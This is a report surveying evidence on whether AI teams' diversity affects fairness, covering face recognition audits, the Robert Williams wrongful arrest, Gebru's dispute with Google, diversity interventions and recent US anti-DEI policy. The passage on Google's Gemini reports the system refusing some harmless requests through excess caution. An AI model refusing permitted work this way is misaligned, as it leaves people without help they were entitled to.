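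The second audit also covered two companies that the first had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and that of Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5%. Those rates resemble the other companies' rates in the first audit, which suggests that public criticism caused much of the other companies' improvement. But there are no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they may have improved too. The companies in the first audit could also have tuned their programs to its 1,270 portraits, in which case their improvement would be smaller on other faces.

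Microsoft and IBM probably did not change the mix of their engineers much in a few months, so their existing staff could apparently fix a good deal of the problem once somebody had measured it and embarrassed the companies. That weakens the claim that a homogeneous team cannot build a fairer product, but it is consistent with the claim that such a team may fail to notice a fault. Gebru, who helped expose the fault in Microsoft's product, was working at Microsoft Research when the audit appeared.

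### Face recognition in US government tests

Guessing gender is a different task from recognising a particular person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition, complained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people often cited studies of gender guessing as evidence about face recognition.

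A face recognition algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, normally the same for everyone, the system reports a match. A false positive, or false match, is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

For a 2019 report, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. False negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three, and in American police mugshots they were lowest for Black people.

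An algorithm that gave higher scores to any two Black faces, whether or not they belonged to the same person, would produce both more false matches and fewer missed ones for Black people. But Grother and colleagues warned that the low rate of missed matches might instead reflect differences in the time between photographs.

The technology has since improved greatly. The slides *Face Recognition* (Grother, June 2026) compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and another from 2025 matched them easily. But false match rates still depended on demographics for most of the submitted algorithms. One algorithm from 2023 wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, about 220 times its rate of 1 in 16,000 for pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35.

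### Algorithms developed in China

Grother and colleagues found in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but that a number of algorithms from China had low ones, sometimes lower than for white faces. This finding is the closest thing to audit evidence about the makers of a system.

These algorithms still had some bias. Grother gives detailed results for the one he presents as the most accurate, which the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. Among women over 65, it wrongly matched roughly 1 in 5,000 pairs from China, 1 in 660 from Poland and 1 in 150 from India. Its error rate was lowest for Chinese people and much higher for several other groups.

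Chinese engineers seem to have built systems that work well on Chinese faces, which fits the diversity claim, but the cause may be training data, since Chinese companies probably have far more photographs of Chinese people. Grother and colleagues treated a developer's location as a stand-in for the racial mix of its training data, not of its staff, and said they had not investigated causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's running summary of its tests, false positives can vary between groups because the training data contain too few faces from some of them.

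Customers are another possible cause. A phone company in Shenzhen would quickly hear about a face lock that opened for the owner's colleagues, while a company in Ohio might not. Data, customers and staff vary together between countries, so comparing countries cannot separate their effects. It would be better to give engineers in China and the United States the same photographs, or to give one team two different sets. Cowgill and colleagues similarly varied the data in their experiment.

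In the 2019 tests, Grother and colleagues also found exceptions that had little to do with where a company is based. They could detect no difference in false positives between groups for some highly accurate algorithms that search a whole database, including ones from the French company Idemia and the Japanese company NEC. Such algorithms can use the other faces in the database to correct for group differences. A developer that decides to reduce the disparity can therefore do so through technical work.

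*Gender Shades* adds little on this point. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ because earlier research had found that systems developed in Asia and the West tended to do better on faces from their own regions. But their test photographs were all of members of African and European parliaments, so they could not test whether Face++ did better on East Asian faces.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool shows more clearly how a workforce's make-up affected a system, though the effect came through its training data. Reuters reported that Amazon trained the tool on CVs it had received over ten years, mostly from men, and that the tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

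Better hiring records might not have solved the problem. Gebru argues that a model trained to predict success at a company will also learn from how the company treats its staff. If managers promote few women, the records will show few successful women, and the model will recommend men.

Hiring more women across the company during those ten years would have changed the CVs, but putting more women on the small team that built the tool would not. A company's past diversity can therefore affect its systems even if the engineers' backgrounds make no difference, but only when those systems are trained on records of its own staff. It would not have this effect at a face recognition company that gets its photographs from elsewhere.

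### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for thirty hours. A face recognition search had wrongly matched him to the person who stole watches from a Shinola store in 2018. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false match (ACLU, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). At least five groups of people could have prevented the arrest.

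**Algorithm makers.** The New York Times, which broke the story, reported that the search software contained algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. Both companies could have measured false matches by race and told customers which versions were out of date. The version matters a good deal, since NEC had submitted one of the algorithms for which NIST found no detectable group difference, and Grother uses Rank One to show how much algorithms improved between 2017 and 2026. He lists continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

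The software vendor, DataWorks Plus, had combined the algorithms into a product for the police. Its general manager told The New York Times that the company did not formally measure the system's accuracy or bias. The company could have tested the complete product on blurred images of Black and white people. NIST's 2019 results were no substitute for such a test, because Grother and colleagues did not use any images from surveillance video.

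Detroit police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driving licence photograph of Williams. A state police analyst could have rejected the still as too poor, since low-resolution images can produce high scores for two different people. An analyst could also have checked whether the search had missed other photographs of Williams. If it had, that would have been a reason to doubt the match. The state police did warn Detroit that the result was a lead, not grounds for arrest.

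Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the store and had only watched the same poor-quality video. A detective then requested an arrest warrant and, according to the ACLU, left out facts that would have shown how weak the evidence was. The police could have compared Williams with the man in the video, whom he plainly did not resemble, or asked him where he had been at the time.

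The county prosecutor, Kym Worthy, apologised in June 2020 and said her office should not have approved the case on the evidence the police had gathered. She also said she had refused in 2019 to endorse the police department's face recognition policy because studies had found the technology unreliable, especially for people of colour. Her office therefore had reason to ask for evidence beyond the match and the lineup. The magistrate who signed the warrant did not have the facts the detective had omitted.

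### Why the lineup added so little

The police seemed to have two pieces of evidence, but the second depended on the first. A search compares one face with a very large number of others, so it will often find somebody who looks similar. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is FMR, and the database contains N other people, the chance of at least one false match is roughly

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

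With a false match rate of one in a million and a database of 12 million people, that chance is more than 99.99%. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that the system uses a fixed threshold. In many police investigations there is no threshold, and the system returns a list of the most similar faces, even when the culprit is not in the database.

Showing a witness a face that a search returned for its resemblance to the thief is a poor test of guilt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the suspect is the thief, and a witness would pick out the real thief 90% of the time. In a fair lineup of six, a witness who was guessing would pick an innocent suspect one time in six, so an identification would raise the chance of guilt from 10% to about 38%. But if the innocent suspect closely resembles the thief, the witness might pick him 80% of the time, and an identification would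 raise the chance only to about 11%.

This also limits what the audits can explain about the case. Grother and colleagues point out that if a system always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, differences in false positive rates don't affect how many innocent people appear on the list. The quality of the human review then matters most. Racial differences in the scores could still have an effect, for instance if a high score made an analyst more confident, but nobody has shown that this happened in Williams's case.

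The case fits the problem of many hands, since the error passed through several organisations. There was no responsibility gap, because ordinary police work would have caught the error. It is harder to tell whether diffusion of responsibility played a part, since that depends on whether people did less because they expected others to check. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* says that evidence from the lawsuit exposed failures to train detectives in basic investigation and legal requirements. Detectives who don't know how to test a lead may fail to do so even when they know it is their job.

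### The 2024 settlement

Detroit paid Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported for the Associated Press. It also agreed to new rules, listed in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024):

| Weakness in the Williams case | Rule under the settlement |
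|---|---|
| The police went straight from a match to a lineup | They need independent, reliable evidence before holding a lineup |
| A match and a lineup led to a warrant | The detective must document other evidence, and two supervisors must approve |
| The lineup could repeat the search's mistake | It must use a different photograph of the suspect, and witnesses see one photograph at a time and state how confident they are |
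| The still was blurry | Forms must record its quality and how many other photographs of the suspect the search missed |
| Prosecutors might not know how weak the search was | They must receive the forms whenever anyone is charged |
| Detectives lacked training | Officers must learn the rules and the risks, including higher error rates for people of colour |

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The police must also review every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and tell prosecutors about any in which the only evidence was a match, or a match and a lineup.

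The settlement's rules bind only Detroit. They place no new duties on the makers of the algorithms, on DataWorks Plus or on the Michigan State Police, so another city could buy the same product and repeat the mistake. The rules may still apply to the right people, because the detectives were best able to find out whether Williams had been at the store.

Earlier written rules had not prevented the arrest. The police department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that officers were working under general policies at the time, and that it later created a specific policy requiring three independent sign-offs. But the ACLU of Maryland quotes a Detroit directive, in effect from September 2019, four months before the arrest, under which a match was already only a lead, so the timing of the two policies is unclear.

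In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after another false match. She was eight months pregnant, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Extra signatures evidently don't help much if each person can approve the same weak evidence. The 2024 settlement is more promising because it specifies what the detective must find before the supervisors sign.

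### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team. She and several colleagues wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* discussed the models' energy use and the racist and sexist language in training data too large for anyone to check. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, set conditions for taking her name off, and said that if Google didn't meet them she would arrange a date to leave. In early December Google ended her employment with immediate effect.

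Gebru said that Google had fired her, and that she had offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday but had not resigned. In a message, her manager also criticised an email Gebru had sent to an internal group for women and their allies. In that email, she had complained about how Google treated under-represented staff and urged colleagues to stop doing diversity work that changed nothing.

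Google said that Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He wrote that the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. He said that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, and that the company had refused and accepted her decision.

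Google and Timnit Gebru largely agree on what their emails said but disagree on whether she resigned or was fired. Some current and former colleagues disputed Dean's explanation, saying that internal reviewers normally checked papers for confidential material, not for how well they covered earlier research. Thousands of Google employees and outside supporters signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised for how Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at the company. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying that she had moved confidential files outside the company.

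Whichever account is right, the dispute shows that a prominent researcher whose job was to study harm could lose that job in an argument over publishing her findings. It cannot show how much her race or gender mattered, because no comparable white or male colleague sent the same emails about the same paper. It also cannot show how much Google was reacting to the paper rather than to her ultimatum and her criticism of its diversity work.

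Earlier, at Microsoft Research, she had helped expose a serious fault in a Microsoft product, and the company responded with a better version. The Google paper questioned a technology much more central to Google's business, and the problems it raised were harder to fix with an update. This may have made the second criticism riskier, although two episodes at different companies are not enough to establish that.

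The dispute probably also worried people outside it, such as the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed. An employee who decides to keep quiet after reading about such a case leaves no public record, so the effect could be large but hard to measure.

### How far selected cases can support a general claim

The NIST tests support the broadest conclusions, because they cover algorithms from 99 developers and millions of faces. But developers submitted the algorithms voluntarily, and some were prototypes that no customer used. Buolamwini and Gebru tested only three companies, partly because those companies offered public demonstrations. Their results show that some products on the market had serious disparities, but not how common such disparities were.

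Wrongful arrests are even harder to count. The Federation of American Scientists reports at least nine documented US cases tied to face recognition as of March 2026. There is no matching count of police searches, so an error rate cannot be calculated from these cases. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since some people never learn that the police used face recognition.

The race of the victims is also much weaker evidence of racial bias in the algorithms than NIST's measurements are. The ACLU had publicised three wrongful arrests in Detroit by 2023, all of Black people. But about 78% of Detroit's residents are Black, so there is a 47% chance (0.78³) that three residents picked at random would all be Black.

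Harm can also be unequal when the algorithm is unbiased. Grother explains that the number of false matches depends on the algorithm, whom the police search for, and who is in the database. If officers searched for Black suspects four times as often as for white suspects, Black people could face several times as many false accusations even with equal error rates. Improving the algorithm would reduce false accusations for both groups but leave the ratio unchanged.

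Case histories of failures cannot alone show that dividing the work among many people caused those failures. The search that led to Williams passed through many hands, but so do searches that lead to the right person. Researchers would need to compare the number of mistakes in police departments that give one person a clear duty to check matches with the number in departments that don't. Detroit's review of its warrants since 2017 could provide part of this comparison because it includes correct matches. Legally required audits could provide similar records for other systems.

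## Evidence on ways to change who does the work

The pipeline account of the shortage of women and of Black and Hispanic people in machine learning is that too few of them study the subject and apply for jobs. Better teaching and scholarships would address this. The rival workplace account is that employers reject qualified applicants from these groups or treat those they hire so badly that they leave, which changes to hiring, pay and management would address.

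### Entry, rejection and departure

Women are only about a quarter of applicants to North American computing doctorates, so most of the gender gap exists before admission. This is the best evidence for the pipeline account. The AI Index (2021) found that Black graduates earned an average of 3.1% of new computing doctorates over ten years and Hispanic graduates 3.3%, apparently counting only US residents. It also found little change in the white share.

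West and colleagues objected that companies use the pipeline as an excuse. In 2016 Facebook's head of diversity blamed public education for the company's low numbers, but 91 other large Silicon Valley companies hired higher percentages of Black, Latino and multiracial employees that year, so Facebook could probably have done better with the graduates available. The comparison doesn't show that all 92 companies could have raised their percentages at once, because they were competing for many of the same people.

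Hiring experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether employers are biased against women. In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues, 2012), 127 science professors assessed the same application for a laboratory manager job, under either a man's or a woman's name. They rated the man as more competent and offered him more money. In *National hiring experiments reveal 2:1 faculty preference for women on STEM tenure track* (Williams and Ceci, 2015), professors chose between excellent hypothetical candidates for tenure-track jobs and preferred the woman by about two to one. The results may differ because the laboratory applicant had a mixed record, which left more room for prejudice. Neither experiment involved AI companies.

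*The changing career trajectories of new parents in STEM* (Cech and Blair-Loy, 2019) reported that 43% of American women in science and engineering left full-time work in those fields after their first child, compared with 23% of men.

A simple model shows how much departures could matter. Let p be women's share of newcomers, and let k be women's yearly rate of leaving divided by men's. If the field stays the same size and these rates don't change, women's share of the field will settle at

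p / (p + k(1 − p))

| Women's share of newcomers | Women leave at the same rate as men | 1.5 times the rate | Twice the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 27% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 33% |

The first row uses women's share of recent American bachelor's degrees in AI-software subjects. Even if women were leaving twice as fast as men, equalizing the departure rates would raise their share only from 16% to 27%. Departures matter even less in a fast-growing field, because most people in it arrived recently. So better retention can't produce an even split unless women also make up a larger share of entrants.

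Entry also depends on employers, who hire fewer women as members of technical staff than the supply of graduates would suggest. Some students may avoid the subject because of what they hear about the workplace. Kuhlman and colleagues argued that concentrating on education neglects people from under-represented groups who are already available.

### Conferences, mentoring and scholarships

Women in Machine Learning began in 2006, and Timnit Gebru and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe founded Black in AI in 2017. Both groups run workshops alongside NeurIPS for their members to present research and meet possible employers and collaborators. According to the AI Index, attendance at the Black in AI workshop and submissions to it both grew 2.6-fold between 2017 and 2019, while accepted papers grew 2.1-fold. The share of submissions accepted therefore fell by about a fifth, so easier acceptance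 does not explain the growth.

These figures measure interest in an event, not its effect on careers. The organisers could measure that effect by comparing people who narrowly won a travel grant with those who narrowly missed one, and checking five years later who still worked in machine learning. Some barriers are also outside a workshop's control. In 2018, Canada refused visas to many African researchers who had planned to attend in Montreal.

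Freire, Porcaro and Gómez (2020), in *Measuring Diversity of Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, noted that nobody knew what effect mentoring, travel grants and special workshops had on the field. They proposed tracking the make-up of conferences every year. Their own figures, which rely partly on guessing gender from names, show a rise in women's share:

| Women's share of | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
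| NeurIPS authors | 9.5% | 20.0% |
| NeurIPS organisers | 21.3% | 47.1% |
| ICML authors | 7.7% | 15.5% |
| ICML organisers | 29.4% | 37.9% |

The author figures come from a random tenth of the papers, but the rise looks too large to be just sampling error. There was no comparison group, so the support programmes may not have caused it. The increase in women's share of NeurIPS organisers may partly reflect a drop in the total number of organisers. The percentages fit 13 women among 61 organisers in 2017 and 8 among 17 in 2020, which would mean the number of women fell even though their share more than doubled.

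Randomised trials outside AI give better evidence for mentoring. Dennehy and Dasgupta randomly assigned 150 women starting engineering degrees to a female student mentor, a male one or none (*Female peer mentors early in college increase women's positive academic experiences and retention in engineering*, 2017). After a year, all the women with a female mentor were still studying engineering, compared with 89% of those without a mentor and 82% of those with a male one. Each group had only about 50 students, so the gap between 100% and 89% is five or six people. A later follow-up found that some benefits lasted until a year after graduation.

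Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020) tracked careers for longer in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* More women applied for a two-day mentoring workshop than it could take, so the organisers chose participants by lottery. Women who won a place were more likely to stay in academia and to get a permanent post at a highly ranked university. Economics is also mostly male, so a similar workshop might well help women in machine learning. The trial did not cover race and included only people who already had doctorates.

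Financial aid can affect what students study. In *Can Financial Aid Help to Address the Growing Need for STEM Education?* (2018), Castleman, Long and Mabel compared students in Florida just above and just below the income limit for an extra grant. Among students well prepared in maths and science, eligibility raised the number of science and engineering credits they completed by 20% to 35%. The state gave these grants according to need, not race or gender, so such a scheme would help under-represented groups only to the extent that their members are poorer.

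### Anonymous review and changes in hiring

The organisers of a 2017 conference on web search and data mining tested anonymous review on 500 real submissions. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin reported in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017) that seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. If reviewers who could not see the names would recommend a paper 20% of the time, multiplying the odds by 2.10 would raise that to about 34%.

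The evidence on gender was weaker. Reviewers who saw the names seemed somewhat harder on papers by women, but the difference was not statistically significant in this experiment alone. Anonymous review may therefore help researchers at little-known universities, including many historically Black ones, more than it helps women at famous laboratories. NeurIPS and ICML already hide authors' names, so they have little to gain, and reviewers can often identify the authors anyway from a version posted online.

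Removing names from job applications can reduce minority candidates' chances of being hired. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) found that when the French public employment service removed names from some applications, participating firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. The firms had volunteered, and many were probably already willing to make allowances for minority applicants, which they could not do without names. Firms that discriminate might have responded differently, but they had less reason to take part.

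In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci also tested the use of AI to assess applicants for a technology job. Women were more likely to finish their applications if they expected an AI system to assess them. Human evaluators scored women lower than men, but the gap disappeared when the evaluators could also see the AI system's scores. Amazon's abandoned tool would have had the opposite effect, so this result depends on the system and its training data.

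### Training, pay reporting and managers' duties

Diversity training is common, but there is little evidence that it changes who gets hired or promoted. In *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (2019), Chang, Milkman and colleagues randomly assigned about 3,000 employees of a global company to an hour-long course on bias or a course on another subject. The training improved some attitudes but had little effect on behaviour, such as whom employees chose to mentor.

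Compulsory diversity training for managers may be worse than none. Dobbin and Kalev (2016), in *Why Diversity Programs Fail*, analysed three decades of data from more than 800 American firms. Five years after a firm introduced compulsory training, the share of Black women in management had fallen by 9% on average, and the shares of white women, Black men and Hispanic people had not improved. The 9% is a relative change, so a share of 2% would have fallen to about 1.8%. Voluntary training and mentoring programmes were each followed by gains for several groups. However, the firms chose their own programmes, so those that made training voluntary may have differed in other ways.

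*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) analyzed 708 workplaces and found that the diversity of managers increased most after an employer made somebody responsible for increasing it, for instance by appointing a member of staff or a committee to set goals and check progress. Training and mentoring also worked better at these employers. Less diffusion of responsibility could explain this, but employers that appoint someone may simply care more about diversity.

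West and colleagues recommended that companies publish pay by race and gender for every type of job. Denmark has required larger firms to produce pay statistics by gender since 2006. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) compared firms just above and below the size cutoff and found that the law narrowed the pay gap by about two percentage points, or 13%, mainly by slowing the growth of men's pay. Pay reporting may therefore make a workplace fairer without bringing many more women into it.

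All these studies measured attitudes, jobs or pay. None tested whether the organisations later made fairer products, so even if an intervention makes a workforce more diverse, we still don't know whether that diversity leads to fairer products.

### Taking part without a job

People can influence an AI system without working for its maker. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with a charity in Pittsburgh that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of how they would choose where a delivery goes. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and the system counted the rankings as votes. The participants thought the process was fair, and the researchers found that the system would distribute food more fairly than the charity's staff had.

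*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers across Africa who gathered texts, trained translation systems and judged the results themselves. Many had no formal training in the subject. The network produced the first standard tests of translation quality for many of the more than 30 African languages it covered. Speakers of a language have knowledge that outsiders can't easily replace, so the case for including them is clearer than most arguments for diverse teams.

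Many companies offer much less than this. They hold a workshop, ask people what worries them, and then decide alone. Sherry Arnstein, an American planning expert, classed this kind of consultation as tokenism in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), because the people consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. Sloane, Moss and colleagues apply the criticism to AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warning that companies can use participation to make a harmful system look legitimate, and that people who label data or report faults often do unpaid or badly paid work. The Pittsburgh participants had more power than most because the system counted their votes in every delivery, although the charity could still have switched the system off.

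A more modest proposal is to publish who tested a system. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record to accompany each evaluation of an AI model. It would cover who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The section on evaluators would include their expertise, their track record and the social position from which they approach the work. To protect privacy, the evaluators could give these details as anonymous totals for the whole team.

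Few developers or outside evaluators publish this information. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025:

| Information about the evaluation | Reports that gave it |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 |
| Evaluators' access, computing power or time | 7 |
| How the evaluators were chosen, or their conflicts of interest | 3 |
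| When the results would be out of date | 0 |

An audit card could show that nobody who tested a chatbot for racist abuse belonged to the groups it might abuse. Members of a target group sometimes recognise hate speech that others miss, so this would be a reason to doubt a good result. But anonymous totals offer little privacy in a team of four, and an outsider can't easily check them. Staufer and colleagues also graded reports only on what they disclosed, so an evaluator who explained that nobody had reviewed the work could get full marks for that item. Publishing a card doesn't give testers the power to delay a launch, and experts interviewed for the study thought that other evaluators used such reports more than policymakers did.

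### Merit, equal treatment and tokenism

Critics of diversity programmes argue that employers should choose the best candidate, and that favouring an applicant for her race or sex wrongs the person who would otherwise have got the job. Neither this objection nor the case for fair access depends on how the product turns out. American law is largely consistent with the critics' view. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group who sue for discrimination need not meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else.

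The argument is strong against quotas and jobs reserved for one group, but weak against measures that remove an existing advantage. Reviewers who favour a paper because its authors work at a famous company are not rewarding merit, so hiding the authors' names makes reviewing fairer to everyone. Advertising a job at more universities can give an employer a better choice of candidates without favouring any of them at the final stage.

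President Trump's March 2026 order on government contractors, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026), attributes higher staff turnover, poorer teamwork and extra costs to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but cites no evidence. Studies of team diversity have found average effects on performance close to zero, which gives little support to claims of either large gains or large losses. However, these studies compare diverse teams with other teams, not companies that have DEI programmes with companies that don't.

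Another objection, which many supporters of diversity share, is tokenism. A company may give one woman a visible post without influence, or expect her to speak for all women. At NeurIPS, women made up 42.9% of keynote speakers, evidently three out of seven, in every year from 2017 to 2020, while their share of authors was between 7% and 20%. Organisers can easily change such a short list, so the share of women on it is almost no evidence of who does the research, though the speakers may still have encouraged younger women.

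### Gemini's images and the order on "woke AI"

Some critics fear that diversity aims make AI systems less truthful, and their best example is Google's Gemini. In February 2024, when users asked it for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, it produced images that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also drew popes and America's founders with the wrong race or sex. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

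The criticism of the product was fair, but the case is poor evidence about staff diversity, because a team of any make-up could have made Google's decision about outputs, and Google has not published who built or tested the feature. Testing a few historical prompts would have exposed the fault. The original problem was also real, since image generators trained on pictures from the web tend to exaggerate stereotypes, for example by drawing nearly every doctor as a white man.

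An image generator can make a factual error when asked for a soldier in the German army of 1943. But a request for "a doctor" does not specify a country or a year, so any mix of people in the results reflects somebody's choice, even if it matches the training data. Correcting a bias can also make a system more accurate, as Cowgill's experiment with skewed data showed.

In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which used the altered popes and founders as an example. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it named DEI as an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. The order covers only models that the government buys, not sales to other customers or the make-up of a developer's staff. But developers may prefer to sell everyone the same model, and a developer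 that fears losing government business might drop a useful correction for bias along with a clumsy one.

### US federal action since January 2025

The main federal campaign against DEI concerns employers and universities. An order of 21 January 2025 required government contractors and grant recipients to certify that they ran no DEI programmes that broke anti-discrimination law (Venable, 2026). The order also tied the certificate to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover several times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Trump also repealed a 1965 order that had required contractors to take affirmative action to hire women and minorities.

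Companies cut their diversity programs quickly, some before federal policy changed. Meta ended its hiring goals and its rule that managers consider a diverse set of candidates ten days before Trump took office. Google dropped its hiring goals in February 2025 and mentioned its duties as a federal contractor. IBM closed its diversity department around the time the Justice Department began investigating it in May 2025, according to HR Brew's *IBM agrees to pay $17 million* (2026). The University of Michigan closed its central diversity office in March 2025. Federal pressure was clearly a major cause, but Meta's timing suggests that some executives were also responding to the election or already wanted to make the change.

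The order of March 2026 is more specific. It bars contractors from treating people differently by race or ethnicity in hiring, promotion, contracting, the use of resources, or access to training, mentoring and clubs. A contractor that breaks the rule can lose its contract and be barred from others. The definition does not mention sex, so it does not cover a mentoring scheme for women, although other anti-discrimination laws might. The order could well cover a contractor that recruits raters by race, as some researchers recommend for testing chatbots. According to the National Law Review, it probably does not apply to research grants, so universities remain mainly under the 2025 rules.

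Three large contractors settled with the government in 2026:

| Company | Date | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | April | $17.1 million |
| Deloitte | August | $21.5 million |
| Lockheed Martin | November | $29.5 million |

The Justice Department's *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination* alleges that IBM tied bonuses to demographic targets, changed interview criteria to produce diverse lists of candidates, set goals by race and sex for its business units, and limited some mentoring and training to certain groups. No court found IBM liable. Lockheed Martin's case also concerned bonuses, which allegedly disadvantaged white workers (Miller, 2026, *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5M to resolve racial bias claims*). The Justice Department's *Deloitte Agrees to Pay $21.5M to Resolve Alleged Employment Discrimination Violations* (2026) describes Deloitte's settlement as part of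 the same campaign. In 2019, West and colleagues urged AI companies to tie executives' rewards to hiring and keeping people from under-represented groups. A contractor that followed this advice today would risk a similar investigation.

The courts have let the orders stand but read them narrowly. In February 2026, the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals held that a broad challenge to the January 2025 orders was unlikely to succeed. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the court did not define unlawful DEI or approve the government's enforcement methods, and employers can still challenge particular actions. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Anti-DEI Orders to Proceed as Appeals Court Ends Block* reported that the ruling concerned emergency relief, so the case returned to the lower court.

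In October 2026 a judge in Baltimore declined to block the March order. He reasoned that it bans only intentional discrimination by race or ethnicity, which federal law already prohibits. Nineteen states and Washington, DC, were challenging the order in a separate case (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*).

The government had less success in court when it cancelled research grants. Zinshteyn (2026), in *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to cancel UC research grants over DEI*, reported that it ended more than $900 million of grants to University of California researchers between January and July 2025, on subjects that included American history and disease. Lower courts ordered agencies to restore almost all of the grants. An appeals court found that researchers would probably succeed in arguing that the government had punished them for their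 perceived views, violating their right to free speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on 16 November 2026, but did not settle the constitutional questions, as Lotz (2026) noted in *SCOTUS gives DEI a boost after national assault*.

As of early December 2026, American employers may still run diversity programmes, but using race or sex to decide who gets a job, a bonus or a place on a course carries a serious legal risk. Anonymous review, grants based on need and mentoring open to everyone carry much less risk. The best mentoring trials tested schemes for women only, so nobody knows whether such schemes would work as well if men could join.

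## Evidence on ways to assign responsibility

A promise to check for bias means little if nobody can enforce it. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a professional body, that can make the actor explain a decision and may impose a penalty. The actor need not have caused the harm. For example, a company director may be held accountable because she can explain what happened, or because her company can afford to pay. On this definition, a measure assigns responsibility only if it specifies who must do what, by when, and what happens if they don't.

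### Impact statements and checklists at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement covering both good and bad consequences for society. About 9% of submissions lacked one, but authors of accepted papers had to add it before publication. The conference told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, although it could reject a paper on ethical grounds (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*).

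*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 published papers. The average statement was 169 words long. In 10% of papers, the authors effectively opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable". This rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

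Of the 300 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, 24% mentioned bias or fairness, 19% privacy and 6% effects on jobs. Some authors used "bias" in a purely statistical sense, so fewer than 24% discussed discrimination. Others listed only benefits. Still, 98 of the 100 influential earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues studied mentioned no harm, so the requirement probably made researchers write about harm more often.

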